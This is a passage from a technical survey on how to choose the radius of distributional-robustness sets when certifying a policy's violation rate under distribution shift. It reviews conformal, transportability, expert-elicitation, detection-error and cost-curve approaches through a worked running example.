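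Ai and Ren use the method for prediction intervals, but the same division works for policy cost. Suppose the violation rate in the running example is still 5% after reweighting, and the conditional radius is 0.01 nats. The certified rate is then at most 8.4%, and the policy passes. A single ball around the joint distribution needs a radius large enough to cover the covariate shift too, and in the worst case that whole radius can go toward adding violations. The table shows the results of both methods for the three amounts of covariate shift in Ai and Ren's simulations.

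| Covariate shift (nats) | Radius of a joint ball | Certified rate, joint ball | Certified rate, separate radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 9.9% | 8.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.26 | 27% | 8.4% |
| 0.64 | 0.65 | 44% | 8.4% |

The joint ball does worst when the new site differs greatly in features that do not affect safety. Reweighting uses the observed values of those features, so it does not have to assume a worst case for them.

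The simulations use 50 features, 2,000 logged cases and 2,000 new ones, a target coverage of 90% and a true conditional shift of 0.01 nats. Ordinary conformal intervals and intervals that only reweighted for the features both missed the target. Intervals from the joint ball covered more than 90% of outcomes and were often infinitely long. With the conditional radius set to its true value, Ai and Ren's intervals covered almost exactly 90% of outcomes, and coverage stayed reasonably close to the target at larger radii.

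The method requires that every combination of features at the new site have some chance of appearing in the log. Errors in the estimated odds reduce coverage. These errors can be large when there are many features, so Ai and Ren also give a version that partly corrects for them.

Ai and Ren suggest estimating the conditional radius from a small number of outcomes at the new site, or reporting the result for a range of radii. Even without its other problems, the conditional part of the Michigan estimate could not supply this radius, because it averages the divergence over voters, while Ai and Ren's guarantee requires a limit that holds for almost every kind of voter.

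### Predicting conditional shift from covariate shift

If the conditional shift at a new site tends to be about as large as the covariate shift, the features alone can show roughly how large a radius to use. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, tested this on two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments, Many Labs 1 (36 sites) and the Pipeline project (29 sites). Together they provide 680 studies of 25 hypotheses.

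For each hypothesis, Jin and colleagues took every pair of sites and treated the first as fully known, but used only the participants' features from the second. They built a 95% prediction interval for the second site's result and checked whether it contained the actual result. Intervals that assumed no difference between sites contained it too rarely. Adjusting for features such as age, gender, education and political ideology did not fix this, and sometimes made the intervals miss more often because they understated the remaining uncertainty. The adjusted estimates were not consistently closer to the actual results either.

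This is consistent with earlier work, cited by Jin and colleagues, on a set of welfare-to-work experiments in which differences in participants' recorded features explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites. Reweighting alone is therefore a poor basis for a certificate, even when people try to run the sites the same way.

The conditional shift was nevertheless predictable in size. Jin and colleagues measure covariate shift as the typical difference in the features' means, in standard deviations:

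t_X = √(average over features of (mean at new site − mean at old site)² / variance at old site).

The measure of conditional shift is the part of the change in the result that the features do not explain, divided by the standard deviation of the unexplained part of the outcome. This measure and the one for covariate shift have no units, so they can be compared. In most pairs of sites, the conditional shift was smaller than the covariate shift. Both shifts tended to be larger between an American site and a foreign one than between two American sites. The pattern depended on the standardisation, and other measures either did not show it or led to much wider intervals.

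Jin and colleagues then built intervals by assuming that the conditional shift is never larger than the covariate shift. These intervals reached the target of 95% coverage for most hypotheses. Worst-case intervals from a KL ball also reached it but were much wider, even though the researchers used data to set the radius. When results for other hypotheses at the same sites were available, the researchers used them to calibrate the ratio of the two shifts. The resulting intervals had coverage close to 95% and were almost as narrow as intervals built with the true ratio.

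In the running example, a violation has a standard deviation of about 0.22. Suppose the features at a new site differ by 0.2 standard deviations and reweighting leaves the violation rate at 5%. A conditional shift of the same size can raise the rate by at most 4.4 percentage points, to 9.4%, so the policy passes. Jin and colleagues also suggest setting the limit by multiplying the normal quantile for a chosen confidence level by a factor such as 0.75. At 95% confidence, this allows a conditional shift 1.47 times as large as the covariate shift. The worst-case rate is then 11.4%, and the policy fails.

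A model of random shift explains both the pattern and the width of the KL intervals. The model divides the population into many small groups of equal size and multiplies the weight of each by an independent random number. The mean of every feature, recorded or not, then moves by a similar number of standard deviations. The conditional shift tends to be smaller because some of the variation in outcomes comes from the experiment's random assignment of treatments, which the model leaves unchanged.

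Under this model, the total KL divergence adds up the changes in all the groups, but their effects on any one average largely cancel. With 100 groups, the worst case in a ball just large enough to contain the new distribution is about ten times the typical change in an average. The KL ball over 100 outcome categories was too large for much the same reason.

Jin and colleagues limit their claims to sites that differ in many small, unplanned ways, as when laboratories follow one protocol and deviate only where they have to. Their counterexample is a pair of studies, one recruiting university students and the other only middle-aged people. Deploying a policy in a new country, or after a change in the law, is closer to the counterexample. People who adapt their behaviour to exploit a policy would completely violate the model's assumptions, because their changes target the policy's weak points.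 The evidence comes from psychology experiments with mostly demographic features, so the ratio of conditional to covariate shift could be quite different in medicine or driving.

### Benchmarks from omitted covariates

Recorded features can also suggest how much an unrecorded one might matter. Ek and Zachariah (2023), in *Externally Valid Policy Evaluation from Randomized Trials Using Additional Observational Data*, consider a randomised trial whose participants differ from the people a policy will eventually serve. From recorded features, a model estimates each person's odds of belonging to the target population and not the trial. These odds may be wrong if an unrecorded factor, such as willingness to volunteer, influences who takes part. Ek and Zachariah limit the error by a factor Γ:

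1/Γ ≤ true odds / estimated odds ≤ Γ.

If Γ is 1, the model is exactly right. To find a plausible larger value, analysts leave out one recorded feature at a time. If they drop age, for example, they divide each person's odds from the full model by that person's odds from the model without age. The spread of these ratios shows how wrong the model would have been if nobody had recorded age.

Ek and Zachariah's example uses a 2013–2014 US health survey to study seafood and mercury in the blood. They divided its 1,107 people into a "trial" of 461 and a target population of 646 according to gender, age, income and smoking history. They treated smoking history as unrecorded and dropped each of the other seven features in turn. Age, income and education mattered most, and even for these the ratios stayed within a factor of two. They conclude that a Γ between 1.5 and 2 is credible if any unrecorded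 factor is weaker than those three. With Γ up to 2, they could infer with 90% probability that a person who eats little seafood has a mercury level below 8 micrograms per litre, a guidance limit for women of child-bearing age.

The limit Γ restricts every weight, whereas a KL radius restricts an average over all of them. If the estimated odds imply no difference between the log and the deployment site, a Γ of 2 lets the violation rate in the running example at most double, from 5% to 10%, which is exactly the budget. Weights between one half and two can produce a KL divergence of up to 0.23 nats, and a KL ball of that radius allows a rate of about 25%. Limiting each weight gives a much lower certificate here, but it requires confidence that no kind of episode will become more than twice as common.

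That confidence rests on the comparison with recorded features. Researchers usually try to record the factors they expect to matter, so the comparison is reasonable, but no data can show that the unrecorded factors are weaker. Several unrecorded factors may also act together. If two independent ones each distort the odds by up to 1.5 times, their combined effect can reach 2.25 times. The method also assumes that people with the same recorded and unrecorded features would respond to a treatment in the same way in both populations, so it covers only changes in who receives the policy.

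The seafood example shows how the method works but doesn't show that it finds the right bound in practice, because Ek and Zachariah created the selection themselves and generated the mercury levels from a fitted model. In a separate simulation, intervals with Γ = 1 fell short of their stated coverage and intervals with Γ = 2 exceeded it. The hidden factor in that simulation had the same distribution as the omitted feature, so the key assumption held by construction.

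### Searching one dataset for its worst subset

An analyst with data from only one site can still look for parts of the data where the policy or model does badly, and prepare for those parts to become more common. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) develops such a method for prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers meant to include the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Each answer gets a score for how poorly it fits the model's prediction, and the set includes every answer whose score is below a threshold.

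The method chooses the radius in four steps:

1. Pick a direction in the space of features, such as increasing age or a weighted combination of several features.
2. Among all slices of the data along that direction that hold at least a given share of the cases, such as a third, find the one where the sets miss the correct answer most often.
3. Repeat for many random directions, and raise the threshold until the worst slice reaches 95% coverage in most of them.
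4. Convert the threshold into a radius by finding the divergence at which the worst-case threshold equals it.

A faster version regresses the scores on the features in half of the data to find one promising direction, then searches only that direction in the other half. Cauchois and colleagues describe their approach to estimating the shift as heuristic. They prove that the faster version finds the worst direction, but only under strong assumptions, such as prediction errors growing steadily along a single direction.

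This search chooses the radius at which the ball's worst-case rate equals the worst slice's rate, and that radius can be much smaller than the slice's distance from the full dataset. In the running example, suppose the worst third of the episodes has a violation rate of 8%. A KL ball with a radius of 0.0081 nats has a worst-case rate of 8%, so the method would choose that radius. The slice's distribution is log 3, or 1.10 nats, from the distribution of all episodes, so the ball does not contain it. An analyst could report the slice's 8% rate without the ball, but the ball extends the same bound to every distribution within 0.0081 nats of the full dataset's.

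The analyst now has to guess the minimum size of a slice instead of the radius. Smaller slices allow more extreme rates, which lead to a larger radius, but they are also noisier. Even if the true rate is 5% everywhere, the worst of many possible slices, each containing a third of a thousand episodes, can easily have a rate of 8%. Like any rule that uses only the log, this method cannot allow for conditions missing from the log, such as icy roads.

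Cauchois and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers, using new test sets that other researchers had built for standard benchmarks by repeating the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Ordinary conformal sets covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images against a target of 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images against a target of 90%. Every version of the search improved coverage without making the sets much larger. This is encouraging because the new images differed from the old ones through accidents of collection, and probably not along any single direction that the search considered.

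They also tested a fixed radius of 0.01, this time for chi-squared divergence, on nine regression datasets with artificial covariate shift. Average coverage stayed above the 95% target on five of them, even though the actual shifts on those five ranged from 0.02 to 3.65, or 2 to 365 times the radius. As in the Michigan study, most of each shift was not in the worst-case direction.

### A fixed radius in a deployed system

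Companies that collect data continuously can treat different weeks as different sites. *Session-Level Dynamic Ad Load Optimization using Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta that decides whether to show a user more or fewer advertisements during a session. Because user behaviour changes over time, the company scores each model on several weeks of data before testing it online. The same data could provide a radius, measured as the distance between the training week and each later week.

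Liu and colleagues instead set the radius to 0.0001 for all their data, including two simulated games about balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. They measure the distance between two distributions by comparing the expected values of a class of functions under each. With this distance, robust training subtracts a small penalty from the model's targets, proportional to the size of its weights. The penalty takes almost no extra computing time, which matters at Meta's scale. But the same radius can represent very different changes in a game and in a news feed, because the functions and the states are different.

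To test the effect of a shift, they trained models on one day's data from before noon and tested them on data from after noon. The score measures how well a model identifies sessions where more advertising raises revenue a lot and reduces user engagement only slightly. On the afternoon data, the robust model scored 0.729, compared with 0.696 for the same type of model without robustness and 0.575 for an older causal model. On the morning data, the robust model scored slightly lower than the non-robust one, 0.777 against 0.785. Some robustness evidently helped, but they compared only one positive radius, 0.0001, with zero, so the results cannot show that it was the right amount.

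The online results do not settle this either. In one three-week experiment, Meta reduced advertising by about the same amount in two groups, choosing the sessions with the system in one group and at random in the other. With the system, time spent rose by 0.10% and the value of the advertising fell by 0.002%, compared with 0.08% and 0.25% with random choice. The system clearly chose better sessions than chance, but it would probably have done so at many other radii, since the radius usually has little effect on the choice of policy.

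Measuring the distance between weeks would base the radius on evidence, but it would not guarantee that the radius is large enough. If behaviour keeps drifting in one direction, the weeks are not exchangeable. Each new week lies farther from the training data than the last, so a radius based on past weeks will eventually be too small.

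## Asking experts how much the environment could change

When no past site or week resembles the setting where a policy will run, someone who knows that setting may still have a good idea of how it differs from the logged data. A transport engineer knows how often it rains in a city, and a nurse knows whether a hospital's patients are unusually old. Neither can say how many nats the city or hospital is from the logged distribution, so the analyst has to ask about things they know and convert the answers to nats.

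### Translating nats into rates and averages

In *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, Robert and Rousseau (2016) call KL neighbourhoods "rather abstract objects" and conclude that one cannot set their size from intuition or subjective knowledge. They are replying to *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, in which Watson and Holmes (2014) use such neighbourhoods to test decisions and acknowledge that choosing the radius is an open problem.

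The usual remedy is to show the expert what changes a radius allows, such as a rise in the rate of some event or a shift in an average. Watson and Holmes cite a proposal by McCulloch to translate every divergence into a change in the probability of a single yes-or-no event, such as a coin toss landing heads.

| Radius (nats) | 0.1% event rises to | 5% event rises to | 50% event rises to | Shift in a normal mean |
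|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0207 | 1.3% | 10% | 60.1% | 0.20 standard deviations |
| 0.070 | 2.9% | 15% | 68.5% | 0.37 |
| 0.140 | 4.8% | 20% | 75.8% | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 6.3% | 23.6% | 80.5% | 0.63 |

The expert's answer depends on which column they see. An engineer might accept that a 5% event could become twice as common, but not that a one-in-a-thousand event could become thirteen times as common, although both changes correspond to 0.0207 nats. Watson and Holmes also doubt that the coin translation works well for continuous distributions.

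A judgement about one event gives only a minimum for the radius. Suppose it rains in 20% of logged episodes and the engineer expects rain in at most 40% of episodes in the new city. A city where it rains in 40% of episodes is at least 0.105 nats from P because of the rain alone, and farther if its traffic also differs.

A ball of that size also allows changes the engineer did not have in mind. Suppose the policy violates its constraint in 10% of rainy episodes and 3.75% of dry ones, for an overall rate of 5%. If only the weather changes and 40% of episodes are rainy, the rate rises to 6.25%. A ball of radius 0.105 allows a rate of 17.6%, because the worst case uses the whole radius to increase the probability of violations rather than the probability of rain.

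It is therefore often better to use the engineer's answer directly. Robert and Rousseau suggest defining the neighbourhood by limits on some quantity of interest, though they leave the details open. In the example, the limit would be 40% rain, and nobody would need to convert it into nats.

*The Value of Human Expertise* (Sturt, 2026) develops one version of this idea. A parent company wants to change the products in a local shop but has too little sales data to model the customers. It believes that the shop's manager, who knows the customers, has already chosen well. If the best past selection earned $21 per customer, the company can discard every model of the customers under which some other selection would earn far more. Sturt notes that such a belief is often only a "vibe", and that the company could hardly say whether the manager was within, say, 31.2% of the best possible result. The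 method therefore gives a guarantee for every possible value of that shortfall.

A safety analyst could likewise discard every distribution under which some other policy would be much safer than the present one. Sturt proves that for convex sets such as KL balls, discarding distributions in this way improves the best achievable guarantee only when choosing a policy after seeing the distribution beats choosing it before. This advantage usually disappears if the policy can pick its actions at random. Discarding distributions can then still tighten the certificate of a particular policy, but it cannot improve the best certificate available.

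Analysts can also show the expert the worst-case distribution, which Watson and Holmes recommend plotting along dimensions that people can interpret. At a radius of 0.2 in the rain example, the share of rainy episodes rises only from 20% to 24%, but the violation rate rises from 10% to 39% in rain and from 3.75% to 19% on dry roads. An engineer could reasonably reply that the policy would not become four times as dangerous in the same weather unless the roads or vehicles were also different. That reply is more useful than an opinion about 0.2 nats because it identifies what would have to change.

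Watson and Holmes try this on schedules for breast cancer screening. They plot the distribution of losses for the best schedule at radii of about 0.008, 0.08 and 0.3 nats, which they match to moving 2%, 5% and 10% of the probability. The match holds only for that problem. In the running example, moving five percentage points into violations takes 0.0207 nats rather than 0.08. Watson and Holmes also suggest capping the radius at the point where 1% of the simulated cases carry 99% of the weight. That cap is about 4.5 nats, but in the running example the certified rate already reaches 100% at 3.0 nats.

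The expert also has to know which distribution the ball surrounds. Watson and Holmes often put it around the Bayesian posterior for a parameter rather than around the distribution of outcomes. With a thousand logged episodes, the posterior for the violation rate has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, so a radius of 0.2 nats lets its mean rise from 5% to only 5.4%. With a hundred thousand episodes, the same radius lets it rise to only 5.04%. Robert and Rousseau warn that a ball around the posterior gives a false impression of robustness when the data are plentiful but the model is badly wrong.

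### How easily could a statistician tell the two models apart?

Economists have a way to choose the radius without making judgements about nats. It comes from robust control, the study of decisions that still work when the decision maker's model is somewhat wrong. In *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003) consider investors who distrust their model of the economy and prepare for a worse one. They argue that sensible investors would not worry about a model that the historical record clearly contradicts.

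To decide what the record contradicts, they imagine a statistician who sees n observations and has to say which of two models produced them. Both models are equally likely beforehand, and the statistician picks the one under which the data are more probable. The statistician can make a mistake under either model, and Okubo, in *On the Computation of Detection Error Probabilities under Normality Assumptions*, defines the overall *detection error probability* as the average of the two error rates. It is 50% when the models are identical and falls towards zero as they become more different.

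The analyst starts with some degree of robustness, finds the worst-case model, and calculates how often a statistician would confuse it with the original model. If this error rate is very small, the worst case is too extreme and the analyst reduces the robustness.

For a shift in a normal mean, the calculation is short. A radius of r moves the mean by √(2r) standard deviations. The statistician picks whichever mean is closer to the sample average, and so makes a mistake when that average strays by more than half the shift. Since the standard deviation of the sample average is 1/√n, the error is

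Φ(−√(n·r/2)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. At r = 0.2, the statistician errs 16% of the time with 10 observations and 1.3% of the time with 50. For a violation rate of 5% against one of 23.6%, an exact binomial calculation gives similar figures, 18% and 2.2%.

Anderson and colleagues apply the method to 200 quarters of economic data. When their figures are converted to nats per quarter, a radius of 0.005 gives an error of 24%, 0.02 gives 7.9% and 0.08 gives 0.2%. They regard models at a radius of up to a little under 0.02 as hard to detect and models at 0.08 as easy to detect. They conclude that a reasonable fear of having the wrong model could explain a substantial part, but not all, of the extra return investors demand for holding shares.

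For more complicated models, they bound the error instead of calculating it. With a constant shift, the bound is ½·exp(−n·r/4), which gives 18% when the exact error is 7.9%. They concede that the imagined test is in some ways "too simple". It compares only two models, treats both mistakes as equally bad and requires a choice after a fixed amount of data. Someone also has to choose the acceptable error, and Watson and Holmes point out that this may be difficult too.

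### Undetectable in the past, but possible in the future

With a thousand logged episodes and an acceptable error of 10%, the detection radius is 0.0033 nats and the certified violation rate is 6.9%. The radius shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as the chi-square radius does, so with a hundred thousand episodes it is a hundred times smaller. The chi-square radius for a thousand episodes, 0.0019, equals the detection radius for an acceptable error of 16%. The detection method therefore produces a sampling radius, although its justification sounds like a judgement about the world.

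Undetectability is a good argument in the setting that Anderson and colleagues study, where investors fear that the model has always been slightly wrong and will stay wrong in the same way. If it had been badly wrong, 50 years of data would probably have revealed it. But a change that begins on the day of deployment does not appear in the log, however large it is.

Balter and Pelsser (2015) argue in *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing* that no strategy can be robust if it relies only on past events, so they base the ambiguity set on a hypothetical future test. The decision maker chooses the test's false-alarm rate, its power (the probability that it detects the alternative when the alternative is true) and the horizon at which it would take place. The set includes every model that the test would detect with a probability below the chosen power.

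With a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, the models in their ambiguity set can diverge by up to 3.08 nats over the whole horizon. Over 50 independent episodes, this is 0.062 nats per episode, and the policy in the running example fails, with a certified rate of about 14%. Over 150 episodes, it is 0.0205 nats per episode, and the policy just passes.

A longer horizon gives a smaller radius because Balter and Pelsser define the horizon as the period in which the decision maker expects no structural break (a sudden change in how the environment works). Someone who expects the model to hold for longer is less uncertain about it. The expert then judges how long the environment will stay stable, which is a more natural question than one about nats. But the resulting radius does not account for a structural break, which a shift radius is usually meant to cover.

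The method is better justified if the operator actually runs the test after deployment. Within 150 episodes, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a shift large enough to double the violation rate, and the operator could then stop the policy. Balter and Pelsser never run their test, and even running it would not prevent the harm done before it finishes. At a violation rate of 20%, 150 episodes contain about 30 violations, twice the 15 that the budget permits.

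### Asking about one feature at a time

Sun, Justin and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts*, ask questions that an expert has a fair chance of answering. Logistic regression predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a person will become homeless. Some of the features come from surveys, and a new wording can change the answers even when people's circumstances stay the same. Sun and colleagues use a Wasserstein ball in which each feature has its own cost of movement:

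1. For each numerical feature, the expert gives a range ±u and the probability ρ that the feature's change will stay within it.
2. The analyst assumes that changes follow a Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero. The cost of moving the feature by one unit is then −log(1 − ρ)/u.
3. For a feature with K categories, the expert gives the probability ρ that a record keeps its category. The cost of changing it is log(ρ·(K − 1)/(1 − ρ)).
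4. The radius is −log θ, where θ is a threshold between 0 and 1.

The threshold comes from a likelihood-ratio test. Under the Laplace curve, the log-likelihood of a change falls in proportion to its size. The costs of all the changes therefore add up to minus the log of their likelihood relative to no change. Limiting the average cost per record to −log θ is the same as requiring a relative likelihood of at least θ per record.

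If an engineer is 90% sure that stopping distances will change by no more than 2 metres, the cost is 1.15 per metre of change. If the engineer is only 60% sure, the cost is 0.46 per metre, so the same radius allows a change 2.5 times as large. For a road surface with three categories and 90% certainty that it stays the same, changing the category has a cost of 2.89. At θ = 0.5 the radius is 0.69, which at 90% certainty allows either an average change of 0.6 metres in stopping distance or a different surface in 24% of episodes.

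The expert's answers determine the relative costs but not θ. Sun and colleagues describe θ only as a level of robustness, where 1 means none and values near 0 mean full robustness. In the simple case where a single feature changes by the same amount in every record, θ has a clear meaning. It is the expert's own probability that the change exceeds what the radius allows. A θ of 0.05 then gives a radius of 3.0, which covers the change with 95% probability.

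With several features, θ has to be much smaller. Under the Laplace assumption, the cost of each feature's common change averages 1, whatever the expert said about it. If five features change independently, 95% coverage needs a radius of about 9.2, or a θ of about 0.0001. If ten do, it needs a radius of 15.7. Sun and colleagues tested θ between 0.5 and 0.99. Their largest radius, 0.69, would cover a common change in one feature only half the time.

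In their experiments on 13 public datasets, they moved each record independently and created 5,000 altered test sets per model from the assumed distributions. Compared with an earlier robust model that weights all features equally, the new method reduced the average calibration error, the gap between predicted and actual frequencies, by up to 36% and the worst calibration error across the test sets by up to 42%. It also kept its advantage when the true certainties differed from the stated ones, for example when all of them were 0.2 lower.

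So the weights are useful even when they are somewhat wrong. But these certainties came from a random-number generator, not from experts, and the shifts had the mathematical form that the method assumes. The method also forbids any change in the outcome labels. If the label is whether an episode violates the constraint, the violation rate cannot change, so an analyst certifying that rate would have to give label changes a finite cost.

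### Choosing which variables may change

Experts may find it easier to say what could change than by how much. Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts*, begin with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In their example, a patient's age affects both the drug a doctor prescribes and the outcome. An expert marks the variables whose distribution may differ at a new hospital, in this case only age. The ambiguity set then contains every distribution in which the ages have shifted by no more than the radius and the outcome depends on age and treatment as before.

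Singh and colleagues adapt this to off-policy evaluation. They reweight the logged outcomes to account for the new policy, average them within each age, and search for the worst mix of ages. Their method requires that the graph include every common cause and that nothing else in it influence the marked variables.

Limiting the kinds of shift allowed can lower the certificate far more than changing the radius. In the rain example, the engineer could set such a limit by saying that only the weather will differ.

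| Radius (nats) | Certified rate, anything may change | Largest share of rain | Certified rate, only weather may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0207 | 10% | 28.5% | 5.5% |
| 0.070 | 15% | 36% | 6.0% |
| 0.2 | 23.6% | 48% | 6.8% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 10% |

If only the weather can change, the worst possible city is one where it always rains, and the violation rate there is 10%. The policy meets its budget at every radius, so the engineer does not have to estimate one.

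The only remaining risk is that something else will change. If the new city has worse drainage, the violation rate in rain might be 20% instead of 10%. With 60% rain, the overall rate would be at least 12%, and no radius for the weather would cover it. Experts can easily miss such a change because they are more likely to think of variables that have changed before. An analyst can guard against this by adding a small radius for changes in how violations depend on the weather, like Ai and Ren's separate conditional radius.

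### Checking the experts

All of these methods depend on people's answers, and people tend to be overconfident. The ranges they give with 90% certainty often contain the true value less than 90% of the time. In the stopping-distance example, an engineer who claims 90% certainty when only 60% is justified makes the allowed change 2.5 times too small.

Two well-known protocols are designed to reduce such errors. In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts first write down their judgements separately and then discuss them with a facilitator, who helps them agree on a single probability distribution. In Roger Cooke's classical model, experts also answer questions whose answers the analyst already knows. The analyst gives more weight to experts whose stated probabilities match the results and whose ranges are narrow. Both protocols work much better for questions about rainfall or stopping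 distances than for questions about a radius measured in nats.

Cooke's approach would be fairly easy to adapt to distribution shift. An operator that has already entered several cities could show experts the log from one city and ask how much the rain, traffic or stopping distances differed in the next. The operator could then check whether the experts' 90% ranges contain the true values about 90% of the time before relying on their ranges for a new city.

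No recent study appears to have asked experts for a radius and then compared it with the shift that followed. An operator whose experts had predicted the distances to at least 19 earlier cities could make that comparison. If the new city is exchangeable with the earlier ones, the conformal rank rule could then correct the experts' next prediction for their past errors, as it does for a model's predictions.

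## Reporting certified cost at every radius

An analyst with no simulator, comparable sites or expert to help guess how far conditions will move can still calculate the certified cost at every radius and publish the results as a *cost curve*. Readers have to make that guess themselves, and can then look up the certified cost at the radius they find plausible. The curve reaches the cost budget at the *critical radius*, the largest radius at which the policy still passes.

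### The shape of the curve

In the running example, the curve starts at 5% and reaches the 10% budget at the critical radius of 0.0207 nats. It then rises to 38% at 0.5 nats, 82% at 2 nats, and 100% at about 3.0 nats.

The curve is steep at first because small changes in the violation rate use up very little divergence. The KL divergence is zero when the new rate q equals 5% and positive on either side, so near 5% it grows with the square of the difference:

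KL(q, 0.05) ≈ (q − 0.05)² / (2 × 0.05 × 0.95).

Solving for q gives a rise proportional to the square root of r.

The curve flattens as the radius grows because KL divergence is convex. If one distribution lies within 0.1 nats of P and another within 0.3, an equal mixture of the two lies within 0.2, and its cost is the average of theirs. The certified cost at 0.2 is therefore at least the average of those at 0.1 and 0.3, so the curve never bends upwards. It also cannot rise above the largest possible cost.

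The slope of the curve at each radius is the best value of a in the dual formula. The certified rate rises by 3.8 percentage points per hundredth of a nat at r = 0.0019, by 1.3 points at the critical radius and by 0.6 points at r = 0.2.

The shape of the curve and the critical radius both depend on the distance used. Under total variation, the curve is the straight line 5% + r and the critical radius is 0.05. Critical radii are therefore comparable only under the same distance.

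### Starting from the budget

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, argue that engineers find it easier to name a tolerable cost than a plausible shift. They define the *stability* of a system at a threshold y as the smallest KL divergence that raises its expected cost to y:

I(y) = inf { KL(Q, P) : E_Q[C] ≥ y }.

When y is the cost budget, this is the critical radius under KL divergence. The only difference is that the analyst starts from the cost and finds the radius, without computing the rest of the curve. The calculation is again a search over one variable:

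I(y) = sup over λ of { λ·y − log E[exp(λC)] }.

In the running example, the best λ is 0.747, which gives 0.0207. Any other λ gives a smaller number (0.0176 for λ = 1), so the result of an imprecise search is again conservative.

The critical radius, 0.0207, also appears in the theory of rare events. If conditions do not change, the probability that m episodes show a violation rate of 10% or more is at most exp(−0.0207·m), or about 1 in 30,000 for 500 episodes. This bound describes random variation under the old conditions, not how likely conditions are to change.

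Namkoong and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated single-server queue with three job types, where a job's cost grows with the square of its time in the system. They compared three scheduling policies over 100,000 runs, with a budget of about twice the lowest average cost.

| Policy | Average cost | Stability at a budget of 3,721 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained on the simulator | 1,869 | 0.225 |
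| Simple priority rule | 1,904 | 0.236 |
| First in, first out | 2,337 | 0.108 |

The neural network has the lowest cost under the training conditions, but the priority rule stays within budget up to a slightly larger radius, so their cost curves cross. At a radius of 0.23, only the priority rule is within budget. When the cost is a violation rate, the curves never cross.

The researchers then simulated five specific changes, such as a sudden surge in arrivals or a gradual slowdown in service, and the priority rule was clearly more robust than the neural network. These results support the ranking, but they do not show that a difference of 0.011 nats matters much in practice. The priority rule also already had a theoretical guarantee against surges in demand.

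Stability can also be hard to estimate when costs have no upper limit, because it then depends on rare, high-cost episodes. For costs with tails like those of an exponential distribution, the estimation error shrinks as 1/√n only if the budget is less than about twice the average cost. With a budget of four times the average, the rate is roughly n^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as much data rather than four times as much. Namkoong and colleagues prove that no estimator avoids this slowdown.

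### The s-value

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, ask how easily a change of population could overturn a statistical finding, such as a positive effect of a treatment. Their measure is

s = exp(−smallest KL divergence that brings the parameter to zero).

The s-value runs from 0, when no permitted shift can overturn the finding, to 1, when the slightest shift would. If the parameter is the policy cost minus the budget, the s-value is exp(−critical radius), which is 0.98 in the running example. It therefore carries the same information as the critical radius on a different scale, and a larger s-value means a less robust finding.

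Gupta and Rothenhäusler intend the s-value mainly for ranking findings. For readers who want a cut-off, they suggest from experience that a value above 0.6 signals instability, but add that the threshold should depend on the shift people expect. A value of 0.6 corresponds to a radius of 0.51 nats. To stay within a 10% budget at that radius, a policy would need a nominal violation rate of about 1 in 4,300. This is far stricter than the standard set by any radius in the running example, and nothing about the deployment site supports it.

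Gupta and Rothenhäusler also define s-values for shifts in selected variables only. In the engineer's example, where only the weather can change, the violation rate reaches 10% only if the share of rainy episodes rises from 20% to 100%. The shifted distribution is log 5, or 1.61 nats, from P, so the s-value for weather is 0.2, compared with 0.98 for unrestricted shifts. They recommend computing such s-values before collecting data at a new site, because the values indicate which variables are worth measuring there.

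One of their examples also shows how the s-value can mislead. Anscombe's quartet is a set of four small datasets with nearly identical regression lines and p-values but very different scatter plots. The s-values of the slope are 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0. In the fourth dataset, ten of the eleven points share one value of x, so the slope depends entirely on the eleventh. Its s-value is still 0, the best possible score, because KL divergence allows only reweightings of the observed points, and the slope is positive under every reweighting for which it is defined.

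### Robust satisficing

Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, also start from an acceptable target, but they control how far the cost can exceed it. *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) sets out the model. For a target τ, the decision maker minimises k subject to

E_Q[C] − τ ≤ k · D(Q, P̂) for every distribution Q,

where P̂ is the empirical distribution and D is usually the Wasserstein distance. The smallest k is the *fragility* of the decision. It is infinite if the decision misses the target even under the reference distribution, as *Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (2023) notes.

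On a graph of certified cost against radius, fragility is the slope of the lowest straight line that starts at the target at radius zero and stays on or above the cost curve. With KL divergence in place of Wasserstein distance, the running example has a fragility of 0.73, so the certified cost exceeds the 10% target by at most 0.73 percentage points for each hundredth of a nat of radius. At the critical radius, the line is at 11.5% and the curve is at 10%. The line touches the curve at a radius of about 0.098 nats, where the certified cost is about 17%.

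The critical radius depends only on where the curve crosses the budget, whereas fragility also depends on the curve at larger radii. A policy whose certified cost exceeds the budget at a small radius, but never by much, has a small critical radius and may still have low fragility. The critical radius is the more natural measure for a hard limit on violations, while fragility suits a budget that an operator can exceed by accepting a penalty.

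*The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023) describes a second version of satisficing, due to Jaillet and co-authors, that finds the largest uncertainty set for which a decision meets the target. This is equivalent to maximising the critical radius over decisions. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) applies the target to the cost that actually occurs, whereas the other versions apply it to an expected cost over a distribution. Its fragility limits the actual cost in terms of how far the outcome falls from its prediction.

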